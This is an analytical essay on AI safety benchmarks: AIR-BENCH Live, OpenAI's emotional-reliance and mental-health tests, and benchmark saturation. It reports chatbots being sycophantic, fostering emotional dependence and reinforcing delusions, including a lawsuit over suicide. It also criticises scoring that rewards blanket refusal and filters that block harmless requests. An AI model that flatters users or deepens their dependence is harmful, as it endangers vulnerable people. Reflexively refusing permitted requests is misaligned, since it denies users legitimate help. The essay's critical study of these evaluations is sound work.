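Suppose a new law requires AI companies to stop their models from helping anyone copy another company's model weights. The classifier would probably sort this requirement under "System & Operational Risks", then "Security Risks", then "Confidentiality". If no category there covered model weights, it would propose a new one, and GPT-5.4-mini would write the prompts and grading instructions for it.

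Naphade and colleagues also used the sixth step to replace the old prompts. The models scored 0.06 lower on average on the new English prompts than on the old ones.

### The 21 new categories

The pipeline found 31 clauses that didn't fit the old list and turned them into 21 new categories. Seventeen of the clauses came from the United States and six from China. The other eight came from Canada, the EU, the UK, the OECD and international commitments on AI safety. Naphade and colleagues count these sources as seven jurisdictions, although the OECD and the international commitments aren't jurisdictions in the usual sense.

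Many of the clauses aren't law either. Ten of the 17 American ones come from NIST's Generative AI Profile, which is voluntary guidance. The new categories therefore cover what public bodies consider risky, not only what they prohibit.

The new categories cluster around four harms:

| Harm | Type |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Security, not content |
| Autonomous cyber attacks | Security, not content |
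| Manipulation of elections with synthetic media | Content, because the fake image, recording or text is itself harmful |
| Violations of children's privacy | Partly content, for example when a model reveals a child's personal details |

None of these is a form of toxicity. The rewritten prompts in the old hate and harassment categories matter more to a toxicity evaluator than the 21 additions.

The additions also have little influence on the overall score because they make up 21 of 335 equally weighted categories, or 6.3%. A model that refused every old prompt and complied with every new one would still score 0.94. Separate results for the new categories would reveal such a failure, but the published table gives averages for about 45 mid-level categories, which combine old and new prompts.

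The number of new harms also depends on how finely the list divides them. AIR-BENCH 2024 already had categories for attacks on computer systems and for political manipulation. Naphade and colleagues argue that the additions involve new mechanisms rather than slight variations on old risks. Their argument is convincing for model weights, but an autonomous cyber attack could be counted as either a new harm or a new way of carrying out an old one.

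### Scores for 14 models

Each model received two prompts per category in each of the four languages, 2,680 in all. The table gives the average overall score and the scores for three mid-level categories. GPT-4o and the two Llama models date from 2024.

| Model | Overall | Hate speech | Harassment | Automated decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
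| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
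| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Mistral Large | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

A model's overall score is a poor predictor of its toxicity. Among the 12 models that answered prompts, Grok 4.3 ranked second overall but second to last on hate speech. DeepSeek R1 ranked second to last overall but did better on hate speech than GPT-4o and both Llama models.

Many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The old list has 11 kinds of harassment, which would give each model 88 harassment prompts, but these are only 22 English prompts and their translations. Ten of the models score between 0.48 and 0.60 in the harassment column, which is too close to rank them reliably.

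The very low scores for automated decision-making result partly from the scoring rule. A model gets full marks only for refusing, so a careful and useful answer can count as a failure. The same applies to advice in law, medicine and finance, where Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B both scored 0.00. Those categories come largely from usage policies, in which companies tell customers what they may not do with a model. Answering such a question may let a customer break the policy, but the answer isn't necessarily dangerous.

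### Perfect scores from blocked prompts

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 because the providers' filters blocked every prompt before the model answered, and the benchmark counted each block as a refusal. Their scores therefore reflect the services OpenAI and Anthropic offered on the day of the test, and don't show what either model would have written without the filters.

A service score is useful to a company that buys access with the same filters, but it can change whenever the provider adjusts a filter, even if the model stays the same. It also can't show whether Claude Opus 4.8 is safer than Claude Haiku 4.5, because the test measured a filter for one and the model's answers for the other.

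AIR-BENCH Live has no harmless prompts that would reveal excessive blocking. A program that returned an error message to every request would also score 1.00. Naphade and colleagues acknowledge that the filters may reject harmless requests and say they didn't measure how often this happens.

It is surprising that filters would block everything in a benchmark that also covers cheating on schoolwork and political persuasion. In GPT-5.5's case, OpenAI may have blocked the evaluators' account rather than each prompt individually. OpenAI warns in its *safety checks* documentation that a blocked user identifier gets an error on every later GPT-5 request, and that a whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. Thousands of harmful prompts from one account could plausibly trigger such a block, and harmless requests would then fail too. There is no direct evidence that this happened,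 but the evaluators could have tested for it by sending some harmless prompts from the same account.

Evaluators can avoid mixing the two kinds of result by reporting the share of blocked prompts and the model's score on the rest. Some services provide the information needed to do this. For example, Anthropic's interface returns the stop reason "refusal" when separate classifiers intervene in a response, according to the company's *Handle streaming refusals*. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the share of blocked prompts would be 100%, so there would be no model score to report.

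### Language models at every stage

The 2024 list was compiled without language models to avoid hallucinations, whereas AIR-BENCH Live uses them throughout. GPT-5.4-mini extracts the clauses, writes the prompts and grades the answers, and a larger model from the same family criticises the prompts. If both models misunderstand a clause in the same way, the prompts and the grading instructions will repeat the error, and the error won't show in the scores.

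Naphade and colleagues acknowledge that using a single judge model may have introduced bias. They don't compare its labels with human ones, so the size of the error is unknown. A second judge model from another company and a few hundred human labels, including some for the new categories, would be a reasonable minimum check.

Human review could catch some of the errors, but evaluators can skip the human checkpoints and run the pipeline unattended. The paper doesn't report how many clauses, categories or prompts reviewers rejected, or whether two reviewers would have agreed. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether the 21 categories reflect careful human judgment or mostly the model's proposals.

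*AgenticEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system with the same weakness. It uses language models to break regulations into single rules, write tests for each rule and then write harder tests based on a model's earlier mistakes. GPT-4.1 ran three of the system's four parts, including the grader. GPT-5's safety rate on the EU AI Act fell from 72.5% to 36.4% over successive rounds because the tests became harder, since neither the law nor the model had changed. These rates don't measure how often GPT-5 would break the rules in ordinary use.

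The evidence for AIR-BENCH Live is also less mature, because it is a preprint, while AIR-BENCH 2024 was peer reviewed and published at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. Even for the older benchmark, results vary between test runs. Inspect Evals' *AIR Bench*, an independent implementation, found refusal rates for GPT-4o that differed from the original ones by about 10%. The two tests used versions of GPT-4o from different months, so part of the difference may come from changes in the model.

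### Laws as a source of categories

Taking categories from public documents rather than developers' intuition lets anyone check why a category exists. It also brings in harms that researchers in one country might overlook. But a harm usually has to attract political attention before a government writes about it. Naphade and colleagues note that regulators began to address model-weight theft and autonomous cyber attacks only in the past two years.

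Company policies can fill some of these gaps. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* found that these policies covered more risks than government documents did, and gives self-harm as an example of a risk that companies addressed in more detail. The original method used both kinds of document, but AIR-BENCH Live searches only government and other public sources. It would therefore miss a change such as Meta's revision of its hate speech rules in January 2025.

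Laws also differ on what counts as harmful. The category "Disrupting Social Order", which includes subverting state authority, comes only from Chinese regulations and companies. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* describes Chinese efforts to enforce some of these rules as censorship. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.61 in this category and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.00, but a European user might reasonably prefer DeepSeek because it refuses less. AIR-BENCH Live helps by letting evaluators select prompts by jurisdiction, but its overall score still counts refusal as the safe answer everywhere.

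The choice of rules can affect results considerably. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Grok 4 scored 53% on NIST's risk framework, 46% on Singapore's principles for AI in finance and 36% on the EU AI Act. The three sets of questions may differ in difficulty, so the scores aren't directly comparable as measures of compliance.

EU documents mention 23 of the 45 mid-level categories, but the AI Act attaches binding requirements to only seven. Failing a prompt in one of the other 16 may not violate any EU rule on AI.

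Companies and governments also withdraw rules. OpenAI dropped its bans on depicting violence and on military uses from its 2024 usage policy, but the AIR list kept both categories because it drew on the old and new versions together. "Disempowering Workers" came only from the US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, yet AIR-BENCH Live still scores models on the category. The pipeline has steps for adding categories but none for retiring them.

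Clear links between rules and tests would make such changes easier to handle. AIR-BENCH Live stores the relevant clauses with each new category, while *Inverting the Shield* (2026) links every generated test to the clause it would violate. If a government repealed that clause, developers could immediately find the affected tests and decide whether the harm still mattered for other reasons.

The pipeline is least suited to harms unlike those already on the list. Its keyword filter looks for known types of harm, so it could discard a clause about people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. Even if the clause got through, the pipeline can add categories only at the lowest level of the tree, so a person would have to create any new branch. When incidents with users draw attention to a harm, companies can add a category for it before a law names it.

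## Emotional reliance on chatbots as a new test category

OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025. On the first version of the test, the share of acceptable responses from ChatGPT's default model rose from 51% to 98% after one update. OpenAI defined the harm, wrote the test and used the same definitions to train the model, so the result mainly shows that the model learned to follow OpenAI's rules. Clinicians who rated the model's answers found a much smaller improvement.

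### Warnings and incidents before the first test

OpenAI had warned of "emotional reliance" more than a year earlier. According to AllSides (2024), the company saw users form emotional relationships with GPT-4o while testing its voice mode, and one user told the model, "This is our last day together." OpenAI noted that people could become dependent on a chatbot that completes tasks and remembers personal details.

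In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. Sycophancy could encourage emotional reliance, a separate problem, because a chatbot that always agrees may become more attractive than friends who sometimes object.

Allan Brooks gave the transcript of his ChatGPT conversations to the New York Times and to Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI. As Axios reported in *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), Adler concluded that OpenAI should have flagged over 80% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for excessive validation, unwavering agreement and telling Brooks that he was unique. Adler wrote that these criteria were OpenAI's own, so the company could already measure some of this behaviour.

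The family of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that an earlier version of ChatGPT helped him plan and carry out suicidal behaviour, according to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*. Lawsuits over chatbots and mental health were still mounting in May 2026, as Axios noted in *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) included a test for sycophancy but none for emotional dependency. OpenAI said that dependency and other forms of distress were hard to measure, partly because they appeared to be rare, and that it was consulting clinicians about its definitions. It later estimated that 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about three, too few to compare two models. OpenAI therefore built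 its tests from difficult conversations. These tests can measure how a model handles such conversations, but not how often they occur.

### The October 2025 tests

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, and published the results on October 27 in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The addendum introduced two sets of test conversations. The emotional reliance set checks for responses that break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The mental health set checks responses to users who may be experiencing isolated delusions, psychosis or mania.

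A companion post, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), treats enjoying conversations with ChatGPT as healthy in itself. OpenAI's concern is exclusive attachment that interferes with a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. In its example, a user prefers talking to AI over real people. The model thanks the user, says it wants to add to what people offer, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations easier.

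More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to this work by writing ideal answers, advising on the approach or rating responses. When several of them judged whether the same response was desirable, they agreed 71–77% of the time.

That range is hard to interpret without knowing what share of responses the clinicians considered undesirable. If the share was half, Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, which is moderate agreement. If it was a fifth, two clinicians would agree on 68% of responses by chance, and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. In either case, a score of 0.976 from an automated grader doesn't mean that clinicians would approve 97.6% of the responses.

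OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways. The table compares them, with the fall in automated-test failures calculated from the published scores.

| Harm | Automated score, August → October | Fall in failures on the automated test | Estimated fall in real traffic | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 → 0.976 | 95% | 80% | 42% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 0.273 → 0.926 | 90% | 65% | 39% |
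| Self-harm and suicide | 0.77 → 0.91 | 61% | 65% | 52% |

*The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o. The other columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5.*

For the two new categories, the automated tests show more than twice the improvement that the clinicians found. The different starting points probably don't explain the gap. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If so, part of the clinicians' 39% came from progress made before the October update.

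The choice of test conversations is a more likely explanation. OpenAI built the sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, which puts the older model at a disadvantage. If two models each failed on a different 10% of conversations, the first would score near 0 on a test made only of its own failures and the second would score near 1, although they are equally safe overall.

OpenAI wrote that it had designed these evaluations to keep scores from saturating near perfect. But the updated model already scored 0.976 on emotional reliance when OpenAI published the test, which left little room to measure further progress.

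### From final answers to simulated conversations

The older tests gave the model a fixed conversation and graded only its next reply. This is a weak test of emotional reliance because the chatbot's earlier replies are already written. If those replies are sober and friendly, the test can't show whether the model itself would have flattered the user from the start and encouraged the attachment it now has to discourage.

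In 2025, OpenAI listed long conversations among the situations where its safeguards could fall short. In a later post on context in sensitive conversations, it noted that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over many messages, or hidden in ordinary talk.

The newer tests use a simulated user who reacts to what the model writes and tries to draw out bad responses. Suppose she says that nobody else understands her. If the model answers that it will always be there for her, she may cancel dinner with a friend to keep talking. If it asks about the friend, the conversation goes differently. The grader checks every message from the model, and the score is the share of messages that comply with policy.

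Scoring each message instead of each conversation makes the scores look higher. Suppose a model complies in 98.1% of its messages and writes 20 messages per conversation. If violations were independent, only 68% of its conversations would be free of them (0.981²⁰ = 0.68). In practice, violations probably cluster in a few conversations, so the share without any would be higher, but it can't be calculated from the published score.

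Simulated conversations also make models harder to compare, because each one receives different messages. A model that calms the simulated user early gets an easier test from then on. That is reasonable if real users react the same way, but it makes the scores depend partly on how realistic the simulation is.

### Scores from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported results for four models in April 2026, when it released GPT-5.5. The July results come from its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

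| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.753 | 0.857 | 0.904 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.955 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.5, as reported in April | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.5, as reported in July | 0.820 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.991 | 0.953 | 0.856 |

The April scores rise quickly and then level off near the maximum, except on self-harm, where GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4. In the July figures, however, GPT-5.5's failure rate on mental health is 18.0%, more than nine times its April rate of 1.9%, while the three older models' scores match their April scores to three decimal places.

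OpenAI doesn't explain this change. It warns that comparison scores come from recent versions of each model and may vary slightly, but a 16-point drop isn't slight. OpenAI may have changed GPT-5.5 after its release, and the version in use by July may have been less safe than the one it first tested. OpenAI may instead have changed the simulated users or the grader and rerun only the newer models. In that case, the July scores for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 would come from a different test.

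GPT-5.6 Sol's emotional reliance score of 0.953 is better than GPT-5.5's score from July but worse than the one from April, so whether it is an improvement depends on which score is used. The July comparison is probably fairer because it is more likely to use the same test for both models, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this from the published scores.

In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for a ChatGPT update, showed another discrepancy. The new version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on self-harm, down from 0.967 for the model it replaced, so the failure rate tripled. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant but saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the new model with real users. The test's simulated users may create situations too rare to detect in a trial with ordinary traffic, or the test may exaggerate a small change. OpenAI said it would investigate.

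In the same comparison, the emotional reliance score fell from 0.989 to 0.961, which OpenAI did not count as a significant change. A drop of that size would be significant at the usual 5% level with about 240 independent messages per model. The test seems to have the equivalent of fewer than that, perhaps because messages from the same conversation resemble each other. That is too few to reliably rank models that all score above 0.95.

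In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three categories. OpenAI had also renamed the metric from "not_unsafe" to "safe" without changing its definition.

### Training a model on the definition used to test it

OpenAI has detailed guides to sensitive conversations, which it calls taxonomies. They describe good and bad responses, and the company uses them both to train models and to measure the results. This makes sense because a developer that identifies a harm should train its models to avoid it, and both trainers and graders need a written definition to know what to aim for.

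But if the definition leaves something out, both training and testing will miss it. Suppose the guide defines dependence as openly declaring love for the chatbot. A model could learn to respond well to such declarations and score almost perfectly, while doing nothing about a user who never mentions love but consults it before every decision. The estimate of an 80% improvement in real traffic has the same limitation, because OpenAI judged those responses by its taxonomy too.

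Results for voice models suggest that prompts derived from a policy can overstate progress. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports two sets of tests of the company's new voice model. One set used recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and the other used artificial speech with text generated from OpenAI's safety policies and related guidance.

| Emotional reliance test | Previous voice model | GPT-Live-1 |
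|---|---|---|
| Artificial speech based on policies | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Real recordings | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The new model did much better on the artificial prompts, but on the recordings the decline in failures was not statistically significant. OpenAI had chosen the recordings based on earlier voice models' failures, which should have favoured the new one. The difference between the two results is a case of distribution shift. According to OpenAI, real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, users persist in steering the model, and the resulting failures can be subtler and less severe.

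A perfect score on these tests would not show whether users become dependent on the chatbot, because the tests grade only what the model writes. Dependence may develop over months of conversations in which every message complies with policy. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* criticises existing benchmarks for rarely covering the behaviours that matter most to users, and cites growing evidence linking model behaviour to outcomes such as emotional dependence. Researchers would have to follow users over time to find out whether better scores lead to less dependence.

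### Tests by other organisations

Independent tests can avoid OpenAI's definitions, but many focus on harms related to emotional reliance rather than on reliance itself. Spiral-Bench, for example, measures how strongly a model reinforces a user's delusions. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the test runs 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. Kimi-K2, an open model, plays a trusting and easily influenced user who may pursue a conspiracy theory or show manic behaviour. The tested model gains points for contradicting harmful claims or recommending professional help, and loses points for flattery.

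Spiral-Bench doesn't use OpenAI's test conversations, but it does use an OpenAI model, GPT-5, as the judge. If GPT-5 tends to score answers in its own style higher, OpenAI's models could get inflated scores. With only 30 conversations, a few unusual ones can also change the result.

Mpathic, a Seattle company, evaluated six major models using another set of tests, with clinicians leading the design. Axios reported that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but still struggled when risks were subtle or emerged over a long conversation. This fits the results for GPT-Live, although Mpathic tested other models and other harms. It is compatible with OpenAI's score of 0.981 for emotional reliance, but it suggests that a high score on obvious cases is weak evidence of how a model handles subtle ones.

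Single failures are less informative because they show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. In a role-play test of GPT-5 that eWeek described, a character spoke of "purifying" himself and his wife with fire. The model did not challenge him at first and suggested contacting emergency services only after the scenario escalated.

### Stricter rules for teenagers and new laws

Since August 2026 OpenAI has also published separate scores for users under 18, for whom its policy on emotional reliance is stricter. The model must not engage in romantic role-play with a teenager or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. The same flirtatious reply can therefore be acceptable for an adult but a violation for a 15-year-old. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 on emotional reliance under these rules, compared with 0.937 for the model it replaced, a difference that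 wasn't statistically significant.

Governments have also begun to regulate these relationships. In November 2025 Axios reported that some US states were setting limits on the bonds that chatbots may encourage. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires operators to have a protocol against content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. China's rules on humanlike AI services followed on July 15, 2026. A December 2025 draft would have required providers to assess users' dependence on the service and to intervene when users showed signs of addiction.

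Break reminders and similar interventions are features of the whole service, but OpenAI grades only the model's messages in its simulated conversations. A company's model could therefore score 0.98 on emotional reliance while the company still breaks a rule requiring those interventions.

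## OpenAI's disallowed-content tests and the measurement of saturation

In August 2025 OpenAI called its standard test of disallowed content "relatively saturated". The test prompts models for material that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful text or advice on committing crimes. OpenAI moved to a harder set, the Production Benchmarks. Scores in some categories of the new set were soon near the maximum too, while scores for harassment stayed around 0.8.

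A score near the maximum can mean that models have learned to handle the requests in the test, or that the test is too easy or too small to show their remaining failures. Researchers have proposed an index for measuring saturation, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, because changing one technical setting can change its rating of the same scores from highly saturated to barely saturated.

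### From the standard set to the Production Benchmarks

When it released GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that its recent models performed almost perfectly on the standard set, so the results were no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. GPT-5's thinking version scored slightly below the older o3 on one kind of personal-data request and slightly above it on another. OpenAI attributed both differences to chance and planned to stop publishing the set.

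Both sets cover several languages, but most conversations in the Production Benchmarks have several rounds of messages. OpenAI modelled these conversations on real use and deliberately made them difficult. A language model grades the responses, and the metric is again not_unsafe.

On the harder set, GPT-5's faster version was significantly better than GPT-4o at handling requests for illicit help, but significantly worse on threatening hate and one category of sexual content. OpenAI's o4-mini scored only 0.724 on threatening hate, although the company's recent models were almost perfect on the standard set.

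OpenAI's test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) also became saturated. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests from an existing safety test, and GPT-5's thinking version scored between 0.995 and 0.999 in all four categories. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI replaced this test before the GPT-5.4 launch with one that uses attacks that adapt and escalate over a conversation.

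### Scores by category

The table gives the Production Benchmarks results that OpenAI published in April 2026 for four versions of GPT-5, from 5.1 to 5.5.

| Category | 5.1 Thinking | 5.2 Thinking | 5.4 Thinking | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.990 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.979 |
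| Self-harm | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.987 | 0.959 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.916 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.941 |
| Sexual content | 0.933 | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Hate | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Violence | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.846 |
| Harassment | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| Average of the nine | 0.893 | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.918 |

*The averages are calculated from the published scores and weight each category equally.*

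The set as a whole isn't saturated. Almost all of the improvement came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the average has not risen since. Misgraded translation requests in the hate category lowered GPT-5.5's average somewhat, but even with GPT-5.4's hate score, its average would be only 0.926.

Scores for harassment have moved little since GPT-5.2. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, this looks more like stagnation than saturation, because the scores are close together but well below 1. These conversations may be hard for the models, or some of the recorded failures may be grading errors, as OpenAI found for hate. Someone would have to check a sample of the failures to tell which.

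Comparison over time is also difficult because the categories have changed. In August 2025 OpenAI reported threatening hate separately from other hate. By May 2026 it had merged harassment into hate to remove overlaps, so the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no separate harassment score to compare with the 0.822. OpenAI also renamed "violence" as "gore" without changing the test.

The May results cover the faster Instant models, and they show that a newer model can do worse.

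| Category | 5.1 Instant | 5.2 Instant | 5.3 Instant | 5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.943 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.907 | 0.947 | 0.927 | 0.957 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.921 | 0.959 | 0.925 | 0.934 |
| Self-harm | 0.836 | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.878 |
| Hate, including harassment | 0.923 | 0.852 | 0.904 | 0.827 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
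| Sexual content | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.857 | 0.806 |
| Gore | 0.844 | 0.766 | 0.867 | 0.703 |

The newest model scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant in six of the eight categories, but OpenAI found only the declines for gore and sexual content statistically significant. It tested the models without the additional safeguards it uses in ChatGPT, including one against graphic erotic content, so users may not see the full decline.

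### How many conversations are behind a score

The tables don't give the number of conversations per category, but the decimals help estimate it. The extremism scores in the two tables are 0.925, 0.943, 0.981 and 1.000. The smallest set that can produce all four has 53 conversations, of which the models would have passed 49, 50, 52 and 53. This assumes that OpenAI used the same set for both tables and graded each conversation once.

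On that estimate, GPT-5.5's fall from 1.000 to 0.925 comes from four conversations. The exact McNemar test, which OpenAI used for the Instant models, can show whether four is enough to conclude that the new model is worse. It considers only the conversations on which two models got different results. If the models are equally safe, each of these is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a coin. The probability that all four favour the same model is

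2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Six new failures with no new passes would be significant (2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03).

The same test supports the estimate of 53 conversations. A set of 106 would also fit the decimals, but GPT-5.5 Instant would then have had six new failures compared with GPT-5.3 Instant, and OpenAI would have marked the fall as significant, which it didn't.

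A perfect score on a small set also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. If a model passes all 53 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on conversations of this kind runs from 0 to 6.7%. Three perfect scores in a row don't narrow the range much, because OpenAI gave all three models the same conversations.

### Test items chosen because models failed them

OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. This makes the set harder but also creates a selection effect. Some of the original failures will have happened by chance, because a model's output is partly random and a grader can make mistakes. The same model will pass many of those cases on a second run.

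Suppose a model answers 10,000 conversations. It always fails 100 of them and has a 2% chance of failing each of the other 9,900. On one run, it fails those 100 and about 198 of the others. A developer makes these 298 conversations into a test, so the model's starting score is 0 because it failed all of them. If the model takes the test again, it fails the same 100 and about 4 of the other 198, so its score rises to about 0.65 even though the model hasn't changed.

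In general, if qᵢ is the probability that the model fails conversation i, its expected failure rate on the second run is

Σᵢ qᵢ² / Σᵢ qᵢ

Each qᵢ is the chance that the conversation gets into the test multiplied by the chance that the model fails it again. In the example, the result is 104/298 = 0.35. If every failure had a lasting cause, each qᵢ would be 0 or 1, the result would be 1, and the score would stay at 0.

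Developers can avoid this error by rerunning the older model on the chosen items and comparing the new model with that second result. They can also keep only the conversations that the older model fails several times. OpenAI's tables use the latest versions of earlier models, so the earlier models' scores probably come from new runs.

Rerunning an older model doesn't remove its disadvantage on a test built from its own failures, such as the first emotional reliance test. The Production Benchmarks existed before GPT-5.1, so this bias should mainly affect comparisons with earlier models such as GPT-4o. But if OpenAI has since added conversations that GPT-5.1 handled badly, part of the rise in harassment scores from 0.706 to 0.810 may come from the choice of conversations.

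Selection also means the failure rates can't be used to estimate ordinary risk, as OpenAI acknowledges. GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the harassment conversations, but OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of the model's responses in typical use would violate the harassment policy.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues propose an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the uncertainty in those scores. They chose the fifth-best model because most of the benchmarks they studied had results for about five to seven recent, highly capable models.

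The calculation starts with the standard error of each score. If a model passes a share s of the items, a single pass-or-fail result has variance s(1 − s). Averaging over m independent items divides the variance by m, so

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / m)

The variances of the two models' scores add up, which gives the standard error of the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅. R is the gap divided by that standard error, and S is the index:

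R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

S = exp(−R²)

If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the uncertainty, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if S is at least 0.7, and very highly saturated if it is at least 0.9. S is only a convenient scale between 0 and 1, not the probability that the models are equally good.

The critical choice is the value of m. The usual formula would set m to the number of items, n, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest to look unsaturated merely because of their size.

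Suppose the best model scores 1.00 and the fifth-best scores 0.98 on a test with 100 items. The best model's standard error is zero, so the uncertainty in the difference between their scores comes only from the fifth-best model's standard error.

| Number of items used in the formula | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √100 = 10 | 0.044 | 0.45 | 0.82 | High saturation |
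| 100 | 0.014 | 1.43 | 0.13 | Low saturation |

The difference is greater for larger tests, because using all the items raises S to the power √n. For a benchmark with 1,000 items, an index of 0.90 would drop to 0.04.

Using a reduced sample size has some justification, because errors caused by a biased grader or an unusual prompt format don't shrink as a test gets longer. The usual formula can therefore make large benchmarks look too precise. But nothing shows that the square root is the right correction. It reduces a test with 10,000 items to an effective sample of 100.

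The labels also don't match the definition of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues count two scores as statistically indistinguishable if R is at most 1.96, which corresponds to an index of at least 0.02. The models in the example are therefore indistinguishable even with all 100 items, although an index of 0.13 counts as low saturation. Many benchmarks with a "low" index may already fail to separate the top models.

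The index is also weak at the ceiling, where it matters most. The formula gives a perfect score a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. On extremism, GPT-5.4 scored 1.000 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.925, with an estimated 53 conversations. With the full sample, the formula gives an R of 2.07, which would count as a reliable difference, but the exact test gives a probability of 0.125. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although the models answer the same items.

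The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the ceiling. If the top five models scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on 100 items, S would be 0.99, higher than in the example with almost perfect scores. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores. A developer therefore has to look at the scores themselves to know whether models have run out of room to improve or have all stopped improving at about the same score.

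### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks, most taken from the model reports of large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the benchmarks and at least 0.9 for 14.

Those counts depend heavily on the reduced sample size. With the full number of items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band of the five-band index. Their ranking changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence of how saturated the benchmarks are relative to each other than of how many are saturated.

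Its evidence on why benchmarks saturate is also mixed:

- **Private test sets.** Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public benchmarks and those that keep their items secret, and advise developers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 were private. Even if exactly two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the rate among private benchmarks would run from 7% to 93%.
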